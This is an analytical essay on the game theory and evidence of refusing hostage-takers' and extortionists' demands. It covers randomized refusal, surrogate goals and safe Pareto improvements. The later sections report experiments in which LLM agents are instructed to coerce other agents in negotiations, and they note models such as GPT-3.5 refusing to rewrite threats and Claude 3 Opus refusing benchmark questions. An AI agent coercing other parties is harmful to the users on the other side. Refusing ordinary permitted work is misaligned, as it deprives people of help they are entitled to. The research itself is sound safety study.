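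It also does little to restrain deals with foreign states, which hold most of the Americans now in captivity, according to the Foley Foundation's *Bringing Americans Home* (2025). Such states may get a prisoner swap, money or relief from sanctions. Danielle Gilbert, a political scientist who studies hostage-taking, told Northam (2024) that the no-concessions policy was "one of the great myths of U.S. foreign policy". The American record is therefore evidence about inconsistent refusal, and a stricter policy might deter more people.

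### Why kidnappers take Americans anyway

Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains. He gives three reasons why the policy might not have deterred the kidnappers: they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care.

Remote tribal groups and lone individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the kidnappings, about 5 percent. They probably didn't understand the policy.

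Disbelief is harder to count. Some terrorists assume that a rescue or an escape was a disguised deal, and sometimes they would be right to suspect one. Uruguay's guerrillas released the British ambassador in 1971 after holding him for eight months, and the case was seen as a success for refusing to concede. In 2002, a newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had freed him. In 2014, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations with Qatar. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but nobody explained why the group had let him go.

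Jenkins thinks indifference is the most important reason. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings, a third of the total. Most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminal gangs that wanted cash and didn't mind who paid. Many of these gangs are responsive threateners, but they respond to the policy of the family or employer. When Argentina's government refused guerrillas' demands in the early 1970s, the guerrillas turned to companies, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

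Other kidnappers are undeterred in the full sense, because they gain even if nobody pays. A hostage can bring them publicity or protect them from bombing. They may make a demand they know the government will reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

Jenkins could count only kidnappings that took place, not those that the policy prevented, so we can't add 18 and 118 and conclude that the undeterred share is 38 percent.

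### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Simple counts give no sign that refusing protects anyone. In the data Jenkins used, the two countries that most clearly refuse, the United States and Britain, had the most victims. Kidnappers took Britons in 149 cases, French citizens in 143 and Germans in 108. Jenkins found no correlation between a country's policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) came to the same conclusion after counting 1,185 Western hostages since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study from the military academy at West Point, found that kidnappers often seem to seize whoever is within reach.

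This evidence against deterrence is weaker than it looks, because the counts don't adjust for how many Americans or Germans were living and traveling in dangerous places. As Jenkins acknowledges, they also can't show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if Washington had paid ransoms.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate that missing number. They grouped countries by how often terrorists obtained concessions for their citizens, and studied how the number of kidnappings changed over time. Their Bayesian Poisson changepoint model treats kidnappings as rare events that occur at some underlying rate, and lets the data indicate when that rate jumped. They then estimated how terrorists' successes in negotiations affected later kidnappings. Jenkins reports how often hostage-takers won concessions:

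| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that these successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. They put the increase at 80 percent for the EU after 2006 and 72 percent for the ten conceding countries after 2008. They think the United States and Britain avoided an 87 percent increase by refusing.

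Jenkins calls these findings robust but thinks other circumstances may explain part of them. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa during those years, and Europeans were easier to find there than Americans or Britons. A group expanding there would have taken more Europeans and collected more ransoms even if the ransoms encouraged no further kidnapping. According to Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler responds to the simple counts by saying that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, and that conceding would make things worse.

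Both sides could be right. Loertscher and Milton allow that ransoms might lead terrorists to kidnap more people in general, without singling out citizens of the countries that pay. A French ransom would then endanger Americans and Germans too, and comparing kidnappings by nationality would not reveal the effect. A country that refused alone would get little protection, because most of the benefit would go to other countries' citizens. The undeterred share would be close to 100 percent if one country refused alone and much lower if all Western countries refused together.

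The relationship may not be linear either. *Negotiating with Terrorists: The Costs of Compliance* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,435 events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Moderate rates of successful negotiation increased later terrorism, but rates above about 20 percent tended to reduce it. If that is right, a government that usually refuses but sometimes gives in could do worse than one that negotiates often. But governments may negotiate most often with the groups easiest to satisfy, which would produce a similar pattern.

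Jenkins thinks that what happens to the kidnappers matters more than whether a government concedes or refuses. Brazil conceded every time and Uruguay refused, yet kidnappings ended in both countries once the authorities had brutally crushed the guerrillas. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms, often with the FBI's help, but kidnapping became rare after the 1930s because the police caught almost everyone who tried it. Selten's kidnapping game would predict this, since a ransom isn't worth near-certain prison. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Losing some members may deter a group less than having the whole organization destroyed.

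### What happens to the hostages

The evidence on how refusing demands harms hostages is less disputed. New America found that among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from the EU, excluding Britain, went free, compared with 25 percent of Americans and 33 percent of Britons. Americans made up about a fifth of all Western hostages but 41 of the 90 whom captors murdered. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners.

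Differences between captors explain some of this but not all of it. The Islamic State held four Americans in Syria. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It also held 16 continental Europeans there, and 14 of them came home. In March 2013, kidnappers seized two aid workers who were traveling together, David Haines, a Briton, and Federico Motka, an Italian. The same group held both in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and the group beheaded Haines four months later.

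France allows a comparison within one country because its policy changed. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Sarkozy announced a tougher approach, with fewer ransoms and more raids. New America counted 16 deaths of French hostages, 12 of them after that attempt. But Germaneau and four others died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for real or threatened raids, and France never stopped paying ransoms altogether. The deaths may therefore reflect the danger of rescue attempts as much as the danger of refusing to pay.

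### A rough break-even comparison

We can put these figures into the earlier break-even formula if we count only hostages who don't come home as harm and ignore the ransom. Suppose conceding does bring 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings. Then for every 100 kidnappings a conceding country suffers, a refusing country would suffer 53 to 61. The conceding country would fail to recover 19 hostages and the refusing country 40 to 46, more than twice as many, despite far fewer kidnappings. Refusing would be better only if fewer than about 25 percent of the kidnappings (19 divided by 75) still happened despite the refusal.

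Other measures give similar answers:

| Outcome | Refusing country | Comparison group | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not freed by jihadists | Americans, 75% | EU without Britain, 19% | 25% |
| Not freed by jihadists | Britons, 67% | EU without Britain, 19% | 28% |
| Executed by jihadists | Americans, 47% | Other Westerners, 12% | 26% |
| Killed or still captive, all captors, known outcomes | Americans, 28% | All Westerners, 12% | 43% |

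Every threshold in the table is below 53 percent. The gap is much narrower in the last row, which includes pirates and other captors who mostly want money. Refusing looks even worse over the longer period, because an increase of 26 to 57 percent means that 64 to 79 percent of kidnappings would have happened anyway.

The comparison depends heavily on what the 64 to 87 percent measures. Sandler told Horner that each hostage a government gets back by conceding leads to roughly one more kidnapping, and called this "trading one for one". If that is literally true, conceding is much more harmful, because a government that always concedes would also concede for the second hostage, which would lead to a third kidnapping, and so on. If each concession led to 0.87 further kidnappings, 100 kidnappings would grow to about 770. Only 13 percent of those would have happened without concessions, so refusing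 would be clearly better. At 0.64 further kidnappings per concession, 36 percent would have happened without concessions, and conceding would still be better.

The paper's abstract describes a percentage increase in kidnappings, which fits the first reading better. But even the ten conceding countries made concessions in fewer than a quarter of the recorded cases. A country that always conceded might attract more kidnappers than they did, and its undeterred share would then be below 53 percent.

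### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission from the comparison above is the ransom money. The Deccan Herald carried a report that al-Qaeda's kidnappers received about $200,000 per hostage in 2003 and up to $10 million a decade or so later. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. In the comparison, conceding saves 21 to 27 hostages for every 100 kidnappings. It would lose this advantage if the ransoms paid for attacks that took one additional life for every four or five hostages. If only executions are counted, one life for every six to eight hostages would be enough. With ransoms in the millions of dollars, that is plausible.

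Little direct evidence shows what ransoms pay for. A 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, summarized in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, compared changes in the number and severity of attacks by two rival jihadist groups in West Africa, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM and the local branch of the Islamic State. After two ransom payments to JNIM, its attacks became more frequent or more severe within 90 days. Two cases can't establish how many deaths a typical ransom causes, and the groups may have had other income that the study couldn't observe. New America says kidnapping Westerners was only a minor source of revenue for the Islamic State, so refusing to pay would have hurt it less than it would have hurt al-Qaeda.

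Jenkins thinks the no-concessions policy only partly explains the high execution rate among American hostages, because jihadists also wanted revenge for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and for American bombing. If hostility explains the whole gap, refusing causes no additional executions and its deterrent effect is entirely a benefit. But at the 2001–2013 estimates, hostility would have to explain at least 70 percent of the gap between American and EU hostages for refusing to break even. Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists see France much as they see the United States, yet 69 percent of French hostages were released, compared with 24 percent of Britons and 16 percent of Americans. The same calculation for Britain and France gives a break-even share of about 41 percent, still less than 53 percent.

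A hostage's chances of survival also depend on the captor. Jihadists murdered 32 percent of their British hostages, while other captors murdered 6 percent. Jenkins suggests some of the other captors wanted cash and got it from private parties. When a family or employer pays, the government can keep its policy without the hostage suffering for it, but the kidnapper is still rewarded. Such payments may be why most Americans kidnapped by terrorists since 2015 have come home. Jenkins thinks someone has usually negotiated for them, and probably paid in some cases.

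A hostage who hasn't been freed may still be alive. Of the eight Americans taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates, two went free, three were murdered by their captors, one died in an American drone strike, one died during a rescue attempt, and one was still a captive when New America published its report. A government that won't pay has more reason to attempt a rescue, and when jihadists were the captors, 20 percent of rescue attempts killed the hostage. Most kidnapping victims survive. Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, reports that more than 90 percent of Colombia's 40,000 hostages survived, as did 85 percent of al-Qaeda's.

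Some of the harm from refusing to pay ransoms may occur only because other countries pay them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Edwin Dyer, a Briton killed in 2009, as an example of what can happen when kidnappers hold people from refusing and paying countries together. Killing a hostage whose government won't pay puts pressure on governments that might pay for the others. If every government refused, this motive would disappear, and fewer kidnappings would be worth attempting. The studies can't test this, because Western governments have never all refused at once.

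The targets have also changed since Brandt and colleagues' data ended in 2013. ADF Magazine's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) describes research by Laskaris and Walther on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Until the end of the 2010s, most victims of kidnapping for ransom there were Westerners. Extremist groups have since turned to local civilians, because fewer foreigners live or travel in the region. Western governments' refusals to pay ransoms do little to protect local victims, whose kidnappers expect someone else to pay.

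## Conceding at random and redirecting the harm

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms get fewer of their hostages back, and governments that pay may encourage more kidnappings. A target could instead refuse only some threats, chosen at random, so that threatening it isn't worthwhile on average, even though it pays most of the people who still try. It could also try to redirect threateners toward an outcome that doesn't hurt it.

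### Accepting bad offers most of the time

The idea of refusing at random comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Proposers who know that a responder accepts every offer will offer very little. Rejecting everything below $5 gives them a reason to offer $5, but some proposers will offer $4 anyway, perhaps because they honestly disagree about what is fair, and then both players get nothing.

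Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Soares, suggested accepting low offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them. A proposer who offers $4 of $10 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less on average than the $5 a fair offer would have earned. The responder still collects $4 about 83 percent of the time. For an offer of $1, which would leave the proposer with $9, the probability of accepting falls to slightly below 5/9.

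Other random rules also discourage low offers but waste more money. For example, a responder could accept with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer would still do best by offering half, but an offer of $4 out of $10 would fail 60 percent of the time, instead of 17 percent under Yudkowsky's rule. With his rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without making low offers more profitable than an even split.

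Mikhail Samin, who compared precommitted threateners to stones, extends the rule to threats. In his version of Chicken, if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they crash, each loses 100. He takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss over who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin would swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85 on average, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. Samin loses about 4 on average, but would lose 100 if he never swerved.

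### How often a target has to refuse

Let *b*, the target's firmness, be the probability that it refuses a threat. Rigid refusal is *b* = 1. Alice's cutoff of two-thirds is also the lowest firmness that deters her, because it makes no difference to her whether she is unsure of Bob's reply because she doesn't know his policy or because he rolls dice. For any committed threatener, the minimum is

*b** = *g*/(*g* + *k*),

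where *g* is her gain from a concession and *k* is her cost of carrying out the threat. At exactly *b** she is indifferent, so in practice the target should refuse slightly more often.

The formula assumes that she gets nothing if she makes no threat. If she would get *f* instead, the minimum firmness is (*g* − *f*)/(*g* + *k*). In Samin's game of Chicken, the minimum is 3/105, or just under 3 percent.

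In the running example (*c* = 10, *d* = 100), suppose that a threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 40 by carrying out her threat. Then *b** is 20 percent. An undeterred threat costs the target 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 on average, instead of 100. The break-even share is now

*c* / [(1 − *b*)*c* + *b·d*],

which is 10/28, or about 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for rigid refusal. For 100 potential threateners, the target's losses are:

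| Policy | 5% undeterred | 20% undeterred | 40% undeterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always refuse | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Refuse 20% of threats | 140 | 560 | 1,120 |

Refusing at random doesn't deter any more people than rigid refusal does. It saves money because the target pays off most of the threateners neither policy would have deterred, without having to identify them. It also helps with people who haven't heard of the policy. When 5 percent of threateners were undeterred and a tenth of the rest didn't know or believe the policy, rigid refusal lost 1,450, while refusing a fifth of threats would lose about 406.

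### Where random refusal breaks down

The savings depend on the threatener having something to lose. If she gains 10 from a concession, the target's position varies with her execution cost as follows:

| Execution cost (*k*) | Minimum firmness (*b**) | Average loss per undeterred threat | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 19 | 53% |
| 40 | 20% | 28 | 36% |
| 10 | 50% | 55 | 18% |
| 1 | 91% | 92 | 11% |
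| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |

A ransomware criminal who only has to delete a key is near the bottom of this table. If carrying out the threat is free, any chance of a payment makes it worthwhile, so only full refusal removes her reason to try. Bob wouldn't gain much from conceding at random either. Alice's execution cost is half of what she hopes to gain, so he would have to refuse two-thirds of the time. That would raise his break-even share only from 10 to 14 percent.

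The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the target refuses 21 percent of threats because it believes that *k* is 40, but *k* is really 20. The minimum firmness is then 33 percent, so each threat earns the threatener 3.7 on average. All 100 potential threateners make threats, and the target loses 2,890, almost three times what it would lose by always conceding. Refusing too often does much less damage. If the target refuses 40 percent of threats when 21 percent would have been enough, and 5 percent of threateners are undeterred, it loses 230 instead of about 145.

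Samin therefore advises a target to refuse outright if it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. If it knows a little, it should concede only as often as it can be sure won't make threats worthwhile. But this gives the threatener a reason to exaggerate how much she would lose by carrying out the threat, since the target refuses less often when that loss is larger.

Repeated offers are another problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer could start by offering $1, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and offer $5 if the responder refuses. The proposer then gets about $7.20 on average and the responder about $2.80. An extortionist can do something similar by repeating a refused demand instead of carrying out the threat. A target that independently refuses each demand with a probability of one fifth has less than a 1 percent chance of refusing three in a row.

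One remedy is to draw once for each threatener and keep to the result, but a target that does this will miss some good deals, because people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. Samin would turn down every opening offer from someone who might improve on it, explain his policy, and randomize only over the final offer. He would need to know which offer is final, but a bargainer can easily call several offers final.

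Finally, the threatener has to believe that the target really randomizes. When the draw comes out as a refusal, the target loses 100 if it refuses and 10 if it ignores the draw and concedes. An outsider would find this cheating hard to detect, because a target that honestly refuses a fifth of threats still has an 11 percent chance of conceding ten times in a row. By contrast, a single concession would expose a target that claimed to refuse every threat.

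Even small doubts about how often the target refuses can bring threats back. If the threatener thinks the target really refuses 15 percent of the time, a threat earns her 2.5 on average. The target could reduce these doubts by making the draw in public or publishing statistics on its past decisions, but it is hard to imagine a government publicly drawing lots to decide whether to save a hostage.

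### Giving the agent something harmless to protect

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm from refused threats without changing how often the target refuses. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the risks of AI conflict, described the idea in 2017 for people who let an AI system bargain for them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob's AI agent manages his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements.

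Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, but Bob loses nothing.

If the agent treats both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer either. Bob can give her a reason to choose burning by making the agent slightly more sensitive to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes this as a cost ratio. At a ratio of 1.1, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a real threat that would cost Alice $110 to carry out. The difference also compensates her for the risk that the agent doesn't actually care about the burning.

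She has good reason to suspect this, because Bob would be better off with an agent that only pretended to care and then refused. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal works only if it is credible. An AI agent may be more credible than a person if others can inspect its instructions or training.

A surrogate goal fails when the threatener ignores it. Alice may not have heard of it, she may have already committed to the advertisements, or she may hate Bob and have no interest in a harmless substitute. The malware that wiped victims' files ran the same program on every machine, so no victim could have redirected it. Surrogate goals therefore work best against well-informed people who want a concession, and many undeterred threateners are not like that.

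Bob could push Alice toward burning by making his agent less willing to give in to real threats, but that makes things worse when someone ignores the surrogate goal. In the running example, if the agent refuses half of real threats instead of a fifth, the average loss per real threat made rises from 28 to 55.

Surrogate goals can be combined with random refusal, because the threatener's gain and cost stay the same and so does *b**. If 5 of the 100 potential threateners are undeterred and the target refuses a fifth of threats, it loses 140. If three of the five switch to threatening to burn their own money, each of those threats costs the target only the average payment of 8, and its total loss falls to 80. Surrogate goals work less well with rigid refusal, because a threatener gains nothing by choosing the harmless threat if the target will refuse every threat.

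### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can agree to it without first agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

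That matters because each side often expects to win. A driver in Chicken who is sure that the other will swerve won't agree to a coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* how both drivers could still gain from an agreement. In their version, the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. She would never choose this, because swerving is always better for her, but it has the highest combined payoff.

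Before driving, each of them secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to acting on the pair of words in an agreed way. If he writes "dare" and she writes "swerve", she concedes and he pays her 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve. The payoffs, his first, are:

| Choices | Ordinary game | Game with the agreement |
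|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| He dares, she swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| He swerves, she dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choices are better, so both drivers should write down what they would have done anyway. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they choose, and a standoff gives each an average payoff of -2 instead of -9.

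Sauerberg and Oesterheld also simulated randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between the players made such agreements possible much more often. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write, such an agreement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement, called renegotiation, applies after bargaining has failed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that bargain as they would have anyway, but replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems argue over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With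 renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, they fight for control without the device.

People might still reject such an arrangement because it makes conflict less harmful. If Bob loses nothing when Alice burns her money, he will be tempted to have his agent refuse her threats more often. Alice can foresee this and go back to threatening the advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target should therefore bargain exactly as it would have if the threatener had declined to take part. Bob's agent has to keep paying Alice as often as before, even though her threats can no longer hurt him.

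This is also the main drawback for someone trying to discourage threats. A safe Pareto improvement is better than what the parties would otherwise have done, but not necessarily better than other policies. If a target concedes to all 100 potential threateners, when refusing would have kept most of them away, it still loses 1,000 after adopting a surrogate goal, because nobody carries out a threat against a target that concedes.

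The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system from ever changing its values without human approval. The system might later face a threat when it can't reach anyone to ask.

### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

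Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its online directory. Each scenario has a second version in which the threatener will burn the same amount of its own money, and a third with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model advises the person under threat and can only recommend giving in or not giving in. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the model recommends giving in.

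In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats. The researchers didn't know whether that was a reasonable strategy, but it made the test useless, since an agent that refuses every threat necessarily treats burning and real harm alike. Some models also gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The final prompts therefore told the models to ignore threats that don't harm the user and always to give in to highly effective ones, so the experiment provides little evidence of how firm the models would be without such instructions.

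The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples, to answer threats of burning as it answered real threats.
- They split the task into three separate requests. The model first detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and finally answers the rewritten version.
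- They used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Because the requests are separate, the model decides without information showing that the original threat was harmless. If it had evidence that the user would not really be harmed, it might be less likely to give in. Alice has the same worry about Bob's agent.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the models react equally to both kinds of threat. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers worked better than fine-tuning on those of the more powerful GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, which weakens the comparison.

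A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the agent does. Bob doesn't want his agent campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's decisions. They converted their results into approximate changes in probability:

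| Method | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning before the answer | Slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. The researchers favored the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

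The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models had long replaced when the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models would probably detect and rewrite threats more easily. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that an agent can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would notice this, believe it, and choose the harmless one. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

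Real disputes also offer more than two responses. The restaurant owner could run his own advertising campaign to counter the rumors, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a burning banknote would be.

### How newer AI agents answer threats

More recent experiments have put AI agents on both sides of a threat. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. They told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it ways to impose costs. The assistants on the receiving end were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4. The coercing assistant got its preferred time in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent when it had instructions to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 percent of runs ended with no meeting at all. (That figure may be somewhat high, because these negotiations had a limit of eight turns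 instead of the usual twelve.)

The researchers gave the coercing assistant 1 point for its preferred time, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing if there was no deal. If it could have gotten an acceptable time by negotiating fairly, coercion raises its expected score only when it fails less than half the time. At a failure rate of 44.7 percent, the expected gain is small. Consistent with this, coercion raised the score in 9 of the 18 model pairings and lowered it in 7. Most of the breakdowns happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the coercing assistant turned down.

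These targets were therefore close to the minimum firmness on average, though nobody had designed them to be. The threats may explain only part of this result. Some of the models almost never made a threat even when told to, and assistants told only to persuade also ended 34.9 percent of their negotiations without a deal. The targets were firmer when Smith and colleagues had them check proposals against written rules. In that role, they usually named the threat in their rejections and said that it had no bearing on the decision.

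The models in Payne's nuclear crises, which never conceded, were firmer still. According to King's College London's *shall we play a game*, even when one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent reduced its violence only 25 percent of the time. Rigid refusal like this would work well against someone who wants money, but would be dangerous against an opponent who has already committed to an attack.

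The wording of a prompt can also change how models behave. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played governments in a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and the United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9 percent of games. Prompts that emphasized international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought aggression back close to its usual level. Because the models played the United States as well as its targets, the results measure aggression in general, not just resistance to threats.

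An agent whose firmness varies with its role and the wording of a demand is poorly suited to refusing at random, because if its refusal rate falls even slightly below *b**, every responsive threatener returns. An owner who wants to refuse 21 percent of threats would do better to have ordinary software randomly decide whether to refuse, and to use the model only to identify the threat and carry out the decision.

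## How much binding is worth when the threateners are unknown

A target that wants to refuse just often enough has to know what its threateners stand to gain and lose. Most targets must choose a policy before they know who will threaten them or how much harm a refusal will cause. The more firmly they bind themselves, the harder it is to change the policy if they guessed wrong.

### A pledge made before anyone has taken hostages

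Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely a hostage-taking attempt is to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions afterward, and attack if they expect to gain. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four possible endings: no attack, a failed attack, a successful attack followed by concessions, and one followed by a refusal.

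A simple inequality captures the terrorists' decision. Let *s* be the probability that they manage to seize hostages and *b* the probability that the government then refuses. They gain *g* from a concession and *h* from the publicity if the government refuses, and they lose *x* if the attempt fails. They attack if

*s*[(1 − *b*)*g* + *b·h*] > (1 − *s*)*x*.

Suppose that *g* is 10, *h* is 2 and *x* is 5. If the terrorists expect a concession, they attack whenever their chance of seizing hostages is above 33 percent. If they are sure of a refusal, they attack only when it is above 71 percent. If they believe the government's pledge, it therefore has to foil only about 29 percent of attempts to deter them, instead of 67 percent. But if they value publicity as much as concessions, the pledge makes no difference to them.

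According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works in this model only if the terrorists believe it, they gain only from concessions, security is strong enough to stop them from seizing hostages, and everyone knows the payoffs. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, calls all of these assumptions unrealistic. The security assumption matters mainly when the others fail. If the terrorists fully believe the pledge and *h* is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero and they won't try to take hostages, however weak the security is.

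Uncertainty about payoffs is a problem because the government makes its pledge before it knows whom the terrorists will capture. If they seize someone important enough, refusing does more harm than conceding, and the government regrets its pledge. Suppose that conceding does 10 units of harm. Four times in five, losing the hostages would do 5 units of harm, and otherwise it would do 480, so the average harm from refusing is 100, as in the running example. A government without a pledge can refuse when the harm would be 5 and concede when it would be 480, so it loses 6 on average per hostage-taking. If 100 groups would take hostages when there is no pledge, it loses 600 in total. With a pledge, it loses 100 on average for each group that attacks anyway, so the pledge is worthwhile only if fewer than 6 of the 100 groups do.

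The usual break-even share in this example, 10 percent, comes from comparing a pledge with always conceding. Few governments would always concede, and a pledge gains less when compared with deciding case by case. But if the government gives in only for valuable hostages, terrorists have a reason to look for them. If every group finds some, a government without a pledge again loses 10 each time, and the break-even share returns to 10 percent, provided that the groups a pledge doesn't deter keep taking whoever is within reach.

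Children are an example of such hostages. Sandler and Arce describe Israel as a country that refuses to negotiate, yet it was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. In 1988, hostage-takers in the Soviet Union seized children and demanded money and a plane. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Children Held Hostage*, Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly decided to meet the demands himself. Nobody died, Israel arrested the hostage-takers and handed them over, and the Soviet government got back the money and the plane. A binding pledge would have ruled out this concession, though the government lost almost nothing by making it. But the outcome depended on where the plane landed, so one lucky case doesn't show that conceding was a good bet.

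### Why a pledge needs something behind it

Terrorists can expect a government to break a pledge it regrets, so Lapan and Sandler thought that something, such as a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding, must take away its discretion. Rodrik and Zeckhauser, in *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness*, describe the same difficulty in other areas of policy. People expect a government to respond to whatever happens, for example by bailing out a dictator to avoid a bloodbath, and this gives them bad incentives. A government may want to promise not to respond, but it may be unable to bind its successors.

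Reputation can also bind a government, which Lapan and Sandler examined in a multi-period version of their model. A government that expects to be in office for a long time has more future hostage-takings to prevent, so it loses more by conceding. Harichandan (2022), in *Counter-Terrorism Efforts by Government in case of hostage taking*, assumes nearly the opposite, that an unstable government never negotiates because it would gain nothing, while a stable one may. It seems doubtful that an unstable government would gain nothing if the hostages' deaths would bring it down the same week.

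Some refusals need no binding. Laster studies a game, based on a 2008 paper by Nax, in which a "kidnapper" takes hostages only if he expects a concession, while a "killer" always takes hostages and always kills them. If kidnappers take no hostages, every hostage-taker is a killer, and conceding would achieve nothing. A government that understands this will refuse without having bound itself to, and kidnappers who foresee the refusal have good reason not to take hostages.

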